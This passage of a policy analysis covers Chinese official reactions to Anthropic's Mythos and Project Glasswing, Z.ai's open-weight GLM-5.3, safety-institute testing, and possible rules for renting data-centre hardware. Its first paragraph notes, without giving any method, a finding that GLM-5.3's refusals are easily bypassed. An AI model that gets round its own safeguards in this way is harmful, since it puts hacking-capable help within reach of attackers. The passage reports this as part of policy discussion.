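Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's analysis. Z.ai made its argument for wider access in August, so the argument doesn't address the finding that people can easily get past GLM-5.3's refusals.

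Chinese officials have been more concerned about American models. In a September article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of an OpenAI model made for security work. Chen had written in April that military uses of AI were becoming a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

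Project Glasswing can look different from Beijing than it does in Anthropic's description, because Anthropic gave a powerful hacking tool to a group that included several of America's largest technology companies, while Chinese defenders had no equivalent. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China must develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*.

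That argument supports China having such a model, but not giving it to everyone. A closed Chinese model would protect Chinese networks just as well, and it wouldn't help criminals who attack them. Chen's concern about hacking models could give Beijing a reason to restrict models like GLM-5.3.

It is unlikely to do so at Anthropic's request. The Next Web calls Anthropic the most hawkish American lab on China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has accused Alibaba's AI team of training on Claude's outputs. The same recommendation might be better received from a government institute or an international group of scientists.

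### What governments have done

The clearest government action on GLM-5.3 since September has been testing by CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which have both published results. Neither body can delay a release, but their work helps defenders prepare for a model that is already public.

China has the most direct power over the developers of these models. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought tighter Chinese rules might be imminent as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. They saw Beijing weighing the security risks against its technology strategy. Open weights have helped Chinese companies win users abroad, so a strict rule would have a downside for China even if it also made Chinese networks safer.

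Other governments have less influence over what Z.ai publishes, but they could regulate how people run it. The full GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which most attackers would have to rent. Governments could require rental companies to verify their customers and respond to reports of misuse. These rules would not stop attackers who own their hardware, use stolen accounts or rent in a country without such rules. GLM-5.3 Flash would also be harder to control this way because it needs less hardware.
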